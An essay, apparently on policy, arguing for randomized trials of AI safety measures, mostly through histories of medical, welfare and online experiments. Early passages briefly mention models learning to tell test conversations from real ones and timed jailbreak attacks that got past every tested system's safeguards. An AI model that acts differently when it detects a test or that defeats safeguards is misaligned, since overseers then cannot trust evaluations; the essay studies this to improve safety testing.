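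Researchers outside the companies have a harder time. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how much AI helps users. Interviewees described models changing partway through a study and control groups struggling to avoid AI because it was appearing in everyday software. The studies had a median of 110 participants, and the interviewees didn't expect to publish three of the 16 studies, for security or commercial reasons.

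Most of these difficulties shrink when the company runs the trial itself. It can keep an old version running for the people in the study, it decides who gets a safeguard, and it has far more than 110 users. If a developer tells outside researchers that models change too fast to study, it could partly solve that problem by giving them a fixed version.

### Repeating a large training run

Cost is a more serious obstacle for interventions that happen early in training. To test whether filtering its training data makes a model safer, a developer would need to train several models with the filtered data and several with the unfiltered data, since two runs of the same recipe can produce different models.

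Suppose safety scores vary between identical training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the filter improves the score by 2 points. The earlier formula, adapted for scores, gives 2 × 7.84 × 2² / 2², or about 16 runs with the filter and 16 without. At $100 million per run, the experiment would cost $3.2 billion, which no company will pay to test a filter. With models that cost a thousandth as much to train, it would cost $3.2 million.

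Many safety interventions come near the end of training, so they are much cheaper to test. The developer can save the model just before the safety step, then repeat only that step on copies, with and without the intervention. The cost of a full training run is therefore a good reason not to experiment with data filtering on the largest models, but it is a poor reason to leave refusal training untested.

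It is hard to know whether results from small models carry over to larger ones. Nayan and colleagues found that models with at most 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were close to guessing when asked to tell test conversations from real ones. An experiment on such models can't show whether the training would teach a larger model to spot tests. Factors other than size also matter, since one line about a benchmark hardly affected Fable 5.1 but had a large effect on its successor.

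A developer can reduce this uncertainty by running the experiment on models of several sizes. If an intervention works equally well on three models, each ten times larger than the last, it will probably help the next one up. If the benefit shrinks at each step, the developer learns not to rely on it in larger models. Either way, the developer can still run a single check on the full-sized model, which could catch a serious failure.

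### Attackers who adapt

People who attack AI systems can adapt within days and share what they learn, which limits what a trial of a filter can show. Researchers who run drug trials, by contrast, assume that the disease won't change much before they publish the results, though bacteria do become resistant to antibiotics.

A short trial may even make the filter look more effective than it will be after full release. If only 1 percent of users have the filter, few attackers will encounter it, and those who do can try another account. Once it applies to everyone, many more people have a reason to look for a way around it. A filter that blocked 95 percent of attacks in the trial might block far fewer six months later.

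One way to allow for this is to measure how long skilled attackers take to get past the filter, rather than how many old attacks it blocks. AISI has done this with general-purpose jailbreaks. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find such a jailbreak rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tested.

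This was a comparison of successive models, so it can't show which safeguard caused the improvement. A developer could test one safeguard's effect by giving similar teams of testers the same model with and without it, and timing the attacks on each version. It would have to repeat the test with new attackers every few months, because the earlier times may soon be out of date. A good trial of a break reminder should stay useful for longer, because nobody is trying to defeat the reminder.

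## How medicine came to expect trials

Doctors have raised nearly every objection to controlled trials that an AI developer could raise, yet a company today normally can't sell a new drug in the United States without running them. This change took pressure as well as argument. At several points, someone who controlled something doctors or drug companies badly wanted, such as a scarce drug or permission to sell one, made a trial the condition for getting it.

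### A drug in short supply

In 1946 tuberculosis was killing about 25,000 people a year in Britain. American research suggested that a new antibiotic, streptomycin, could treat it, but British firms could barely make the drug and the government had few dollars to buy it. That autumn the United States offered 50 kilograms for $320,000, and the British government bought it for the Medical Research Council (MRC), the state body that funded medical research. *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin* (Yoshioka, 1998) describes emergency appeals on the BBC, a black market, and a flood of requests to the government from patients and doctors. For most patients, the only hope of getting the drug was through the MRC's research.

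Because of the shortage, most people with tuberculosis were going to go without streptomycin whatever the MRC did, so the usual objection to a control group, that it withholds treatment, did not apply. Crofton (2004), who helped run the trial at a London hospital, recalls in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued it would be unethical not to use the limited supply for a proper comparison. Patients in the control group even benefited by getting a hospital bed sooner than they otherwise would have.

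As Yoshioka points out, a shortage can justify leaving some patients untreated, but it doesn't explain why they should be chosen at random. The MRC could have treated every second patient, a method called alternation. But a doctor who knows that the next patient will get the drug can choose whom to send next. Matthews (2026) describes evidence that doctors had undermined an earlier MRC trial, of a serum for pneumonia, by putting older patients in the control group to avoid wasting the serum on them.

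Hill put each assignment in a sealed, numbered envelope, which the trial's central office opened only after accepting the patient. This kept the comparison fair. It also shielded doctors from pleading and bullying, because they had no say in who got the drug. The *British Medical Journal*, which published the results in 1948, noted that the method "removed personal responsibility from the clinician". When a senior physician caught tuberculosis, the MRC got him streptomycin outside the trial rather than break its own rule.

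Of the 55 patients who received streptomycin and bed rest, 4 died within six months, compared with 14 (15 in Crofton's account) of the 52 who had bed rest alone. After a year, the totals were 12 and 24. The trial also showed that the bacteria became resistant to streptomycin within months, and doctors soon learned to combine it with a second drug. The MRC used no control group for tuberculous meningitis. That disease killed almost everyone who had it, so any recovery was convincing evidence that streptomycin worked.

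Researchers have this kind of control only while a drug is scarce. In the United States, production of streptomycin rose quickly and doctors could soon prescribe it, so researchers found it hard to keep their large trials properly controlled. The British trial also relied on keeping patients in the control group unaware that they were in a study, which an ethics board would hardly allow now. The trial still took some persuasion, and Crofton suspects that senior colleagues cooperated largely because of the prestige of the committee's chairman, who had been one of Winston Churchill's doctors.

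Matthews shows that other doctors were slow to change after 1948, which histories of medicine usually treat as the turning point. Hill's own textbook recommended alternation until its 1955 edition. Alternation and similar methods remained the most common approach in trials of care around childbirth until the early 1960s, and nearly a quarter of these trials still used them in the late 1970s. Tuberculosis specialists changed much faster. They went on to test bed rest, which they had long prescribed, and found no evidence that it helped.

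### A law about something else

The streptomycin trial persuaded doctors in one specialty of the value of controlled trials. A law that began as an attack on high drug prices required drug companies to start testing whether their products worked.

Under a 1938 US law, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it was effective. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug regulator, did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on drug prices and extravagant advertising. His bill to tighten the law was still having trouble getting through Congress in 1962, when Americans learned about thalidomide.

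Doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere had given the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs. An American company had applied to sell the drug, but Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports that the company had nonetheless given the drug to 1,200 American doctors, and links the drug to 17 babies born with deformities in the United States. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously on 2 October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a new drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies, and could no longer sell it just because the FDA had not objected.

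The new requirement had little to do with what had gone wrong. Thalidomide was dangerous, but it worked as a sedative, so it could have passed a trial of effectiveness. Kelsey had also blocked it under the old law. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes two drug researchers who argue that even the 1962 rules would not have kept it off the market, because companies didn't normally test drugs on the strain of rodent that would have revealed the damage. The Cato Institute is a think tank that generally opposes regulation, but this argument is hard to dismiss. Congress was frightened about safety, and the bill at hand also dealt with effectiveness. Congress dropped most of the bill's measures on price competition, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases.

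Historians disagree about who deserves the credit. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives most of it to the FDA and its allies in Congress rather than to the disaster. Asterisk's *Reputation FDA's Version*, a former FDA employee's essay on the book, retells one of Carpenter's main examples. In July 1962, Kefauver's subcommittee leaked to the *Washington Post* what became its famous story about Kelsey as the heroine who had kept thalidomide off the US market, timing the leak to rescue the bill.

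Marks (1987), in *Ideas as reforms*, starts earlier, with academic doctors who had been trying since the early 1900s to restrain what ordinary doctors prescribed. Marks argues that private bodies, above all a council of the American Medical Association, shaped American drug regulation in the first half of the century. This conflicts with Carpenter's account of the 1938 law, which again gives the FDA the main role. Bothwell (2014), in *The Emergence of the Randomized Controlled Trial*, gives more weight to government funding and regulation, arguing that their absence, along with individualism among clinical researchers, held trials back until the Second World War, and that large trials grew out of the Cold War enthusiasm for publicly funded science.

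The evidence about 1962 fits Carpenter's account fairly well, though there could have been no leak without the disaster. Thalidomide probably explains why the vote was unanimous. It can't explain why the law required proof that drugs worked, because reformers had wanted that requirement for other reasons.

The FDA then had to decide what "well-controlled" meant. The 1962 law did not mention randomization, and the detailed rules that the agency issued in 1970 also allowed other kinds of control group. Some companies had begun running randomized trials before 1962, but according to Asterisk, the FDA's demands made them standard. Bothwell and Podolsky (2016), in *The Emergence of the Randomized, Controlled Trial*, call the trial a "mechanism for taming the therapeutic marketplace". The FDA could use it that way because companies could not sell a drug without evidence that it worked.

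### Old drugs and new operations

The law also required the FDA to review the drugs it had approved for safety alone since 1938. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* counts more than 3,400 of them. By 1984 the agency had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 cases still pending. About 31 percent had failed, not far from the 40 percent of established practices that failed in Prasad's review of medical research. The FDA's figure has the advantage of covering every drug from the period, not just the doubtful ones. But "not effective" meant that nobody had produced substantial evidence of a drug's effectiveness, so some of those drugs may have worked.

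Companies fought to keep profitable products. In 1969 the FDA moved to withdraw Panalba, a popular combination of two antibiotics that expert reviewers had called hazardous, and its maker, Upjohn, sued. Mintz (1969), the journalist who had received the leak about Kelsey, thought the case raised wider questions about the rights of drug companies. Upjohn lost, and Panalba left the market in 1970. Other cases lasted far longer. The FDA issued one of its final decisions in April 2022, in a case file opened in 1975, and a few cases remain open. Companies can keep selling those drugs in the meantime, so a slow review favours drugs already on sale.

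The law covered drugs but not operations, so surgeons could start performing a new operation without such proof. Forty years after Kefauver-Harris, American surgeons were operating on arthritic knees more than 650,000 times a year, working through small cuts to wash out or smooth the joint. In 2002 Moseley and colleagues reported randomly assigning 180 patients to one of two versions of this operation or to a sham, in which surgeons made the cuts and did nothing else. Neither version reduced pain or improved movement more than the sham did.

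Marks's argument helps explain this gap. Reformers focused on improving the evidence about treatments, and so avoided a harder political fight over who could tell doctors what to do. The 1962 law regulated what companies could sell, but left doctors free to prescribe approved drugs even for untested purposes.

### What insurers would pay for

Insurers can't forbid an operation, but they can limit its use by refusing to pay, since few patients can afford major surgery on their own. Two American cases from the 1990s show how much depended on whether insurers used this power to support a trial.

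In the 1980s doctors began treating severe breast cancer with chemotherapy so strong that it destroyed the patient's bone marrow, then giving her back her own stored marrow or stem cells. Early studies looked promising, but they had no control groups and had probably included only selected patients. Many insurers called the treatment experimental and refused to pay. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to the family of Nelene Fox, whose insurer had refused, and much of the industry began covering the treatment. Several states then required insurers to cover it.

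Once a woman could get the transplant at her local hospital, she had little reason to join a trial that might assign her to ordinary chemotherapy. *Ethical issues in autologous stem cell transplantation (ASCT) in advanced breast cancer* cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of the women treated between 1989 and 1993 were outside trials. It adds that researchers often had to stop trials in women with advanced disease because too few would take part. By the end of the 1990s, more than 20,000 American women had had the transplant, according to *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised*, an essay by a patient advocate.

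The main American trial in women whose cancer had spread began in 1990 and randomly assigned only 199 patients. If one in twenty of those 20,000 women had joined a trial, researchers would have had a thousand. Stadtmauer and colleagues reported in 2000 that 32 percent of the transplant group were alive after three years, compared with 38 percent of those on ordinary chemotherapy, a difference that chance could explain. Meanwhile a South African doctor, Werner Bezwoda, had reported excellent results that turned out to be fraudulent, and the scandal made women even more reluctant to join trials.

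Trials of the treatment in women with high-risk cancer that had not yet spread to other organs gave conflicting results, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2012) in *High-Dose Chemotherapy Followed by Autologous Stem Cell Transplantation as a First-Line Therapy*. Berry and colleagues pooled 15 such trials, with 6,210 women, in 2011 and found that transplants delayed relapse but didn't clearly help women live longer.

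The other case was lung-volume-reduction surgery, in which surgeons cut away the worst parts of lungs damaged by emphysema so that the rest can work better. It spread quickly in the mid-1990s. Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, stopped paying for it over concerns about the number of deaths. Medicare then agreed to pay again, but only for patients in the National Emphysema Treatment Trial, a randomized trial that it helped to fund. *Anxiety is associated with diminished exercise performance and quality of life* reports that the researchers screened 3,777 patients between 1998 and 2002 and randomly assigned 1,218 of them to surgery or continued medical treatment.

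The trial found that surgery carried a large early risk. *Update on Pharmaceutical and Minimally Invasive Management Strategies* reports that 7.9 percent of the surgery group died within 90 days, compared with 1.3 percent of the others. Among patients with the weakest lungs, the death rate was 16 percent after surgery and zero without it, according to *Management of Refractory Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, a later review. The researchers stopped enrolling these patients while the trial was still running. Over the longer term, the two groups died at about the same rate overall, but surgery helped patients live longer if their damage was mainly in the upper lungs and they could do little exercise.

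| | Transplants for breast cancer | Lung-volume-reduction surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Many insurers paid outside trials | Medicare paid only within the trial |
| Patients randomized | 199 in the main US trial of advanced disease | 1,218 |
| Treated before the main result | More than 20,000 in the US | Far fewer after Medicare stopped paying |
| Result | No gain in survival for advanced disease | Helped one group of patients, killed many in another |

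Critics called Medicare's rule coercive, because patients who couldn't afford the operation could get it only by joining a trial that gave them an even chance of being refused it. Richer patients could pay for it outside the trial. These were real drawbacks, but Medicare had no duty to pay for an operation that might be killing people. The realistic alternative was to cover it for nobody, and doctors would have learned nothing from that.

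Medicare had less influence over how surgeons used the result. *Expanding Lung Volume Reduction Surgery Indications* (2025) reports that many centres kept operating on carefully selected patients who didn't meet the trial's criteria. The surgeons may be right about some of those patients, but the evidence is mostly clinical experience, the kind of evidence that had misled people about transplants.

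### What journals would print

Drug companies had to send the FDA the results of their trials, but they didn't have to publish them, so doctors and the FDA saw different sets of results. Turner and colleagues compared the two sets for 12 antidepressants in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008).

The FDA had records of 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, and judged 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective, and only 3 were reported as not positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94 percent had succeeded, but the FDA judged only 51 percent positive. The published results also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did. All 12 drugs still beat a placebo in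 the full data, so the companies had exaggerated a real benefit.

In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of hiding unfavourable trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children. The scandal led a committee of journal editors, including those of the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, to announce a new rule that September. For trials starting from July 2005, their journals would consider the results only if the researchers had entered the trial in a public register before enrolling the first patient.

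Registration makes a trial's existence public, so readers can notice when its results never appear. It doesn't force anyone to publish, but companies lose the cover for silence that Dye described.

Researchers responded quickly, and ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, grew from 13,153 trials in May 2005 to 22,714 in October. Congress had passed a law in 1997 requiring companies to register trials of treatments for serious diseases, but many had ignored it and faced little punishment. A handful of editors achieved more because researchers wanted to publish in their journals. Asterisk credits the FDA with spreading preregistration, but that seems too generous given how suddenly registrations rose after the journals acted.

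Editors had made registration a condition of publication, but many weren't checking the entries. In 2009 Mathieu and colleagues looked at 323 published trials and found that fewer than half had been registered in time with a clear main outcome. In nearly a third of those that had, the main outcome in the article differed from the one in the register.

When researchers did declare their outcomes in advance, a smaller share of trials reported a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, all of which had been registered. This is another before-and-after comparison, and existing treatments had improved in the meantime, which made it harder for new ones to show a benefit. But a fall from 57 percent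 to 8 percent is large enough to suggest that some of the earlier successes had depended on choosing the outcome afterwards.

### Making a trial easy to join

When COVID-19 reached Britain in early 2020, doctors had many ideas about how to treat it but no proven treatment. Researchers at Oxford designed the RECOVERY trial so that overworked hospitals could take part. Staff entered patients through a short online form, and a computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care or to one of several existing drugs. The researchers asked hospitals for little else, since they could get much of the data they needed from National Health Service records.

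Officials removed other obstacles. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* reports that British regulators cut the approval time for trials from months to days and that the health secretary ordered the release of confidential patient data for COVID research. The chief medical officers of the four UK nations wrote to hospitals asking them to enrol patients, and discouraged doctors from using unproven treatments outside trials.

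The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patients on 19 March 2020, nine days after its organizers submitted the protocol. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* calls this delay unique. By 8 June, 176 hospitals had randomly assigned 11,303 patients. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* gives these figures and reports that 6,425 patients were in the comparison of usual care with and without dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. The researchers announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June.

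Among patients on ventilators, 29 percent of those who received dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41 percent of those who didn't. Patients who needed only oxygen benefited less. Among those who needed neither, the death rate was slightly higher with the drug, though chance could explain the difference. Doctors could hardly have worked out this pattern from their own patients, and before the trial many of them had expected steroids to do harm. The health service adopted dexamethasone on the day of the announcement.

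The RECOVERY trial was just as useful for showing which treatments didn't work, including hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that politicians had promoted. It also tested plasma from people who had recovered from COVID. American regulators had let doctors give this plasma to about 100,000 patients in a programme with no control group, so it was unclear whether the plasma helped. RECOVERY assigned 11,558 patients to plasma or usual care, and 24 percent of each group died.

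RECOVERY had advantages that few trials have. One health service treated nearly everyone, COVID filled hospitals with similar patients, and deaths within 28 days were quick and easy to count. British doctors could still decline to take part, and most COVID patients in hospital never entered the trial.

### Control and persuasion

Ranked from the most control to the most persuasion, the five mechanisms look like this:

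| Mechanism | What refusing a trial cost | What still took persuasion | How people got round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 drug law | The company couldn't sell its new drug | Little, once the law had passed | Lawsuits over old drugs; surgery fell outside the law |
| Medicare's payment rule | Patients lost their insurance cover for the operation | Patients had to accept random assignment | Paying privately |
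| Streptomycin shortage | Most patients had no other source of the drug | Senior doctors had to cooperate | Private imports, and later prescriptions |
| Journals' registration rule | Researchers couldn't publish in leading journals | Editors and readers had to check the entries | Not publishing, or changing the outcome |
| RECOVERY | Almost nothing | Each doctor and patient had to agree | Treating patients outside the trial |

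The order of the middle three is debatable. For a year or two, the MRC controlled streptomycin more tightly than Medicare controlled lung surgery. But the MRC's control was bound to end once factories could make enough of the drug, while Medicare could keep its rule until the trial was finished.

RECOVERY, the last of these cases, was by far the fastest, so persuasion can work very well. But the government helped by changing the rules on approval and data, and doctors could see that nobody knew which treatments worked. The organizers of the breast cancer trials also had to rely on persuasion, but their doctors and patients believed in the treatment and could get it outside the trials.

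## How governments and online companies took up random assignment

A government can start a job-training scheme, and a company can redesign a web page, without first proving that either works. Random assignment still spread in both settings, for reasons that also help explain where it stopped.

### Welfare offices

American researchers began running randomized trials of social policy in the 1960s, but they mostly tested simple payments that they controlled themselves. Supported Work, which began in 1975, offered a year of structured, paid work to people who had trouble finding jobs. Ten community organizations ran it, and a new non-profit called MDRC oversaw them. Judith Gueron, who later became MDRC's president, says in Princeton University's *The Work Goes On* (2025) that this was the first time random assignment was used outside researchers' control, in working social programmes.

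Staff agreed to turn away deserving applicants by lottery, though many people had expected them to refuse. Gueron (2016) explains in *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* that they cooperated mainly because the organizations received millions of dollars on that condition. It also helped that the programme had room for only a few of the people who wanted to join. The table shows how many people had worked at some point between 19 and 27 months after the lottery.

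| Group | Offered the programme | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mothers on welfare | 49.1% | 40.6% | 8.5 points |
| Former addicts | 56.5% | 53.0% | 3.5 points, possibly chance |
| Former offenders | 56.5% | 53.3% | 3.2 points, possibly chance |
| Young school dropouts | 62.6% | 62.6% | None |

Single mothers were the only group the programme clearly helped, but an agency that looked at the first column alone would have concluded that it worked worst for them and best for young dropouts.

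In 1981 the Reagan administration ended most federal funding for such studies, and MDRC had to lay off 45 percent of its staff. But a new law had given states more freedom to require welfare recipients to look for work or do unpaid jobs, and MDRC offered to test the programs states were already planning. With a $3.6 million grant from the Ford Foundation, it spent two years trying to recruit about 30 states, and eight agreed. MDRC could afford trials covering 28,500 people because it used the states' own records instead of surveys.

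These states took a political risk. Governors elsewhere were boasting that they had moved tens of thousands of people from welfare into work, without subtracting those who would have found jobs anyway. The states with control groups could claim gains of only a few percentage points. Pritchett's model suggests that officials in this situation should avoid trials, yet no state dropped out. Gregory Coler had run a programme in Illinois that did badly in one of the trials. He sought another trial after taking charge of Florida's welfare agency, having seen how much congressional staff and the press trusted the results.

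People eligible for the new programmes couldn't opt out of the lottery, because the states wanted to know the effect on everyone. Most welfare advocates accepted the lottery, since they considered the work requirements a punishment and the control group was excused from them. They objected much more when California and Florida proposed trials of statewide programmes that included basic education, because the control group would now miss something valuable. Critics called MDRC's staff Nazis and compared the Florida study to Tuskegee, and Florida's legislature nearly banned control groups.

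The argument ended in both states when it became clear there wasn't enough money to serve everyone. Some people would have to go without, as with streptomycin in 1946, and legislators decided that a lottery was a fair way to choose them.

A federal rule probably does not explain why the most influential welfare trials used random assignment. States needed permission, called a waiver, to depart from national welfare rules, and federal officials spent years trying to make a randomized trial a condition of getting one. According to Gueron, they enforced this firmly only from 1992, after those trials. Until then, there was a vaguer requirement to assess each waiver independently, which MDRC's offer satisfied. Gueron is not a neutral witness, but she wrote the fuller history, *Fighting for Reliable Evidence*, with Howard Rolston, who had little reason to play down the rule's importance because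 he was one of the officials who had pushed for it.

By the 1990s some reformers were asking for trials. Minnesota, the Canadian government and a project in Milwaukee all wanted to top up the earnings of people who left welfare for work, and saw a trial as the best way to convince others. Meanwhile, the US federal government had begun a much more ambitious study that randomly assigned 57,000 people across seven sites. Three of those sites directly compared a programme that pushed people to find a job quickly with one that started with education. Over five years the job-first programmes raised earnings at least as much as the education-first programmes, which cost from a third more to nearly twice as much. Many states changed their programmes as a result.

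### Mexico's villages

In 1997 Mexico launched PROGRESA, which paid cash to mothers in poor rural families if their children attended school and the family went for health check-ups. The government couldn't afford to start everywhere at once, and staff first had to check that each village had a school and clinic within reach. Researchers used the delay to run a trial, randomly assigning 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998 and the other 186 to wait about eighteen months.

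The designers also had a political reason to want a trial. Mexican presidents serve a single six-year term, and new presidents usually scrapped their predecessor's anti-poverty programme, even when both came from the same party. Lustig (2011), in *Scholars Who Became Practitioners*, recalls that José Gómez de León, PROGRESA's first director, thought the programme would survive only if respected outsiders showed that it worked. The government hired the International Food Policy Research Institute in Washington to evaluate it.

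In the trial, PROGRESA increased the share of children who went on from primary to middle school, by 5 to 6 percentage points for boys and 7 to 9 for girls. In 2000 Mexico elected Vicente Fox, the first president from an opposition party in more than 70 years. Fox's social development minister was sceptical of PROGRESA, and analysts, including Lustig, defended it in newspaper columns that cited the results. Fox kept the programme, renamed it and expanded it from 2.3 million families to 4.2 million.

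It is hard to know whether the evidence saved the programme. In *Policy-Oriented Research Impact Assessment (PORIA) Case Study* (2007), Behrman interviewed 39 people who knew the programme, and most agreed that the evaluation had helped it last. But Behrman had worked on the evaluation, and Lustig had helped to arrange it. The programme was also popular because it paid millions of families, so it might have survived without a trial. The trial itself was probably less tidy than its reputation suggests. In *A critical analysis of a randomized controlled trial evaluation in Mexico* (2014), Faulkner finds significant omissions and ambiguities in the usual account of how researchers carried it out.

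Politicians can also spoil a trial that is under way, for instance by insisting that a control village get the programme early. King, Gakidou and colleagues (2007), in *A "Politically Robust" Experimental Design for Public Policy Evaluation*, planned for this when they tested Mexico's new public health insurance. They matched similar areas in pairs and randomly chose one area in each pair for an early push to enrol people. If a politician interfered with one area, the researchers could drop that pair and still have a fair comparison from the remaining pairs.

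### When another trial costs almost nothing

In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested lengthening the headlines of adverts on Bing, the company's search engine. Nobody thought much of the idea, and it went untested for more than six months until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. A few hours into the A/B test, an automatic alert warned that revenue was suspiciously high. *Introduction and Motivation* (2020), by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, reports that the increase was real and that the longer headlines raised Bing's revenue by 12 percent, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

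Kohavi, Tang and Xu, who worked on experiments at Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn, say that to test ideas routinely, a company needs thousands of users whose experiences don't affect one another, a product that is easy to change, and software that assigns users and records what they do. The company also needs to agree on a measure of success that it can track within a week or two.

The software is expensive to build, but *Online Randomized Controlled Experiments at Scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes the marginal cost of each test as "approaching zero". Bing was running more than 200 experiments at once by 2013, according to *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013), and later ran more than 10,000 a year. If the system cost $20 million a year to run, each of those 10,000 tests would cost about $2,000. The Active Site biology trial cost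 nearly a thousand times as much.

Companies that could run tests easily also learned to distrust their own judgement. Kohavi, Tang and Xu say that an organization must recognize that it is bad at predicting which ideas will work. A product team can hardly avoid learning this after seeing most of its ideas fail, but a safety team that has never run a trial hasn't had that experience.

### Why revenue and not harm?

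Online companies use their testing systems to catch some harms. A test will show whether a new feature makes the product crash or slow down, because the software records both automatically. The software doesn't record loneliness or lost sleep, so somebody has to choose a way to measure these harms, pay for surveys and persuade product teams to accept the results. Companies already had a funded and accepted way to measure revenue before they ran their first test.

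Harm can also take longer to appear than a test lasts, but Google showed that a company can deal with this if it wants to. Showing more adverts on a search page raises revenue in the short term, but users who see too many bad adverts gradually learn to ignore all adverts. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google ran long experiments to measure this learning, then found short-term measures that predicted it. Partly as a result, Google halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages.

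In Google's case, the slow harm to users also slowly reduced revenue, so the company had a financial reason to measure it. A chatbot that leaves some users lonelier may keep earning money from them. A company could use Google's method to study this, by following two groups for a year and looking for early signs that predict loneliness, but it would have no financial reason to.

A company that measures both revenue and user satisfaction may still not know how to act on the results. Bing combines revenue with signs of user satisfaction in a single score, so its managers have already decided how much of one to give up for the other. Meta had no agreed way to weigh the two when it tested hiding like counts, so its managers couldn't tell from the results how much revenue the benefit to users was worth.

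Cheap software also doesn't reduce the embarrassment and legal risk that can follow a failed test of a safeguard but not a failed test of a headline.

### Scientists and their own procedures

Scientists have been slow to test how they award funding and judge one another's work. In 2007, a review for the research network Cochrane found no study of whether peer review of grant applications improved the research that got funded. In 2012, the economist Pierre Azoulay urged funders in *Turn the scientific method on ourselves* to start running randomized experiments on their own methods.

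Part of the difficulty is that it may take ten years to learn whether a grant was worthwhile. Funders also have a version of the doctors' problem, since an agency that randomizes seems to admit that its experts can't tell which proposals are best. Some funders have now admitted this about applications of similar quality. New Zealand's Health Research Council began choosing among acceptable proposals by lottery in 2013, and the British Academy did the same for its small grants in 2022. Comparing winners with losers can show how a grant affects a researcher's career, but not whether reviewers were right to reject applications before the lottery.

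Journals started earlier, and some of their results were embarrassing. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn reported an experiment at the *British Medical Journal* in which they put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied spotted two on average. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers didn't help, and neither did asking reviewers to sign their reports. Peer review is a kind of safety intervention, meant to keep bad research out of print, and in this case people who used it tested it and published the disappointing result.

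AI researchers have run such experiments too. In 2025 the organizers of ICLR, a major AI conference, tested a system that read reviewers' comments and suggested improvements to any that were vague, mistaken or rude. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, by Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, describes the trial. The organizers randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews for feedback, which the reviewers were free to ignore. Of the reviewers who received it, 27 percent revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average. Reviewers in the feedback group also had longer discussions with the papers' authors.

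A longer review isn't always a better one, so the researchers asked people to compare original and revised reviews without telling them which was which. These people tended to find the revised reviews more informative. But reviewers chose whether to revise, so the 80-word figure describes the most willing reviewers, not the effect of offering feedback to everyone. The trial also doesn't show whether ICLR accepted better papers, which would be much harder to measure because experts often disagree about which papers are good.

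### Running the trial and ignoring the answer

Organizations that run trials don't always act on the results. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 randomized trials in 30 American cities. The trials had tested small changes to letters and other messages, such as rewording a reminder to pay a bill. The changes were cheap and the cities had volunteered to test them, but they adopted the new version after only 27 percent of the trials.

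The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial; the strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference. Cities adopted improvements to existing messages 67 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for messages created for the trial. A city that had reworded its usual bill only had to keep using the new wording, whereas it had to find staff and money to keep sending a postcard designed for the trial.

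Online companies have less of this problem because the winning version of a web page is already running when the test ends. A developer that tests a safeguard inside its real product has the same advantage. One that tests it on a separate research model will need another team to rebuild the safeguard, and that team may have other priorities.

Welfare reform raises a different doubt about how much evidence changes decisions. Ron Haskins, a Republican congressional aide who worked on the reforms, called the trials the best story he knew of research influencing policy. But Gueron says central parts of the 1988 and 1996 laws went far beyond what the trials had found. The economist Henry Aaron argued that research helps advance a policy when it shows at least modest benefits from something politicians already like. By 1996, some politicians were treating the same modest gains as a reason for much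 harsher measures.

### Favourable sites and faraway places

A trial can also mislead because of where it takes place. China has tried hundreds of policies in selected areas before deciding whether to extend them nationally. Wang and Yang examined more than 600 of these experiments since 1980 in *Policy Experimentation in China*. In over 80 percent of them, the test sites were richer than average. Local politicians also helped their careers by putting extra money and effort into making the experiments succeed, but this extra support didn't continue when the policy spread.

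Suppose a policy raises incomes by 6 percent in rich areas and 1 percent in poor ones, and half the country lives in each. A trial with four rich areas for every poor one will show an average gain of 5 percent, but the national gain will be only 3.5 percent. If 2 points of the gain everywhere come from extra effort by ambitious officials, the national gain without that effort is 1.5 percent. Wang and Yang found that the central government didn't fully allow for either the choice of areas or the officials' extra effort when it judged trial results.

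Random assignment within the chosen sites wouldn't have fixed this, because it can't make those sites resemble the rest of the country. An AI developer would have the same problem if it tested a safeguard on its own staff or on users who volunteered to try features early.

Pritchett has made this objection most forcefully. In *Context Matters for Size* (2013), he and Sandefur argue that a weaker study from the right place can be a better guide than a rigorous trial from the wrong one. Suppose a teaching method raises the pass rate by 10 points in one country and 2 in another. Officials in the second country would overestimate the effect by 8 points if they relied on a perfect trial from the first. A biased local study that overstated the effect by 3 points would give them a much more accurate estimate.

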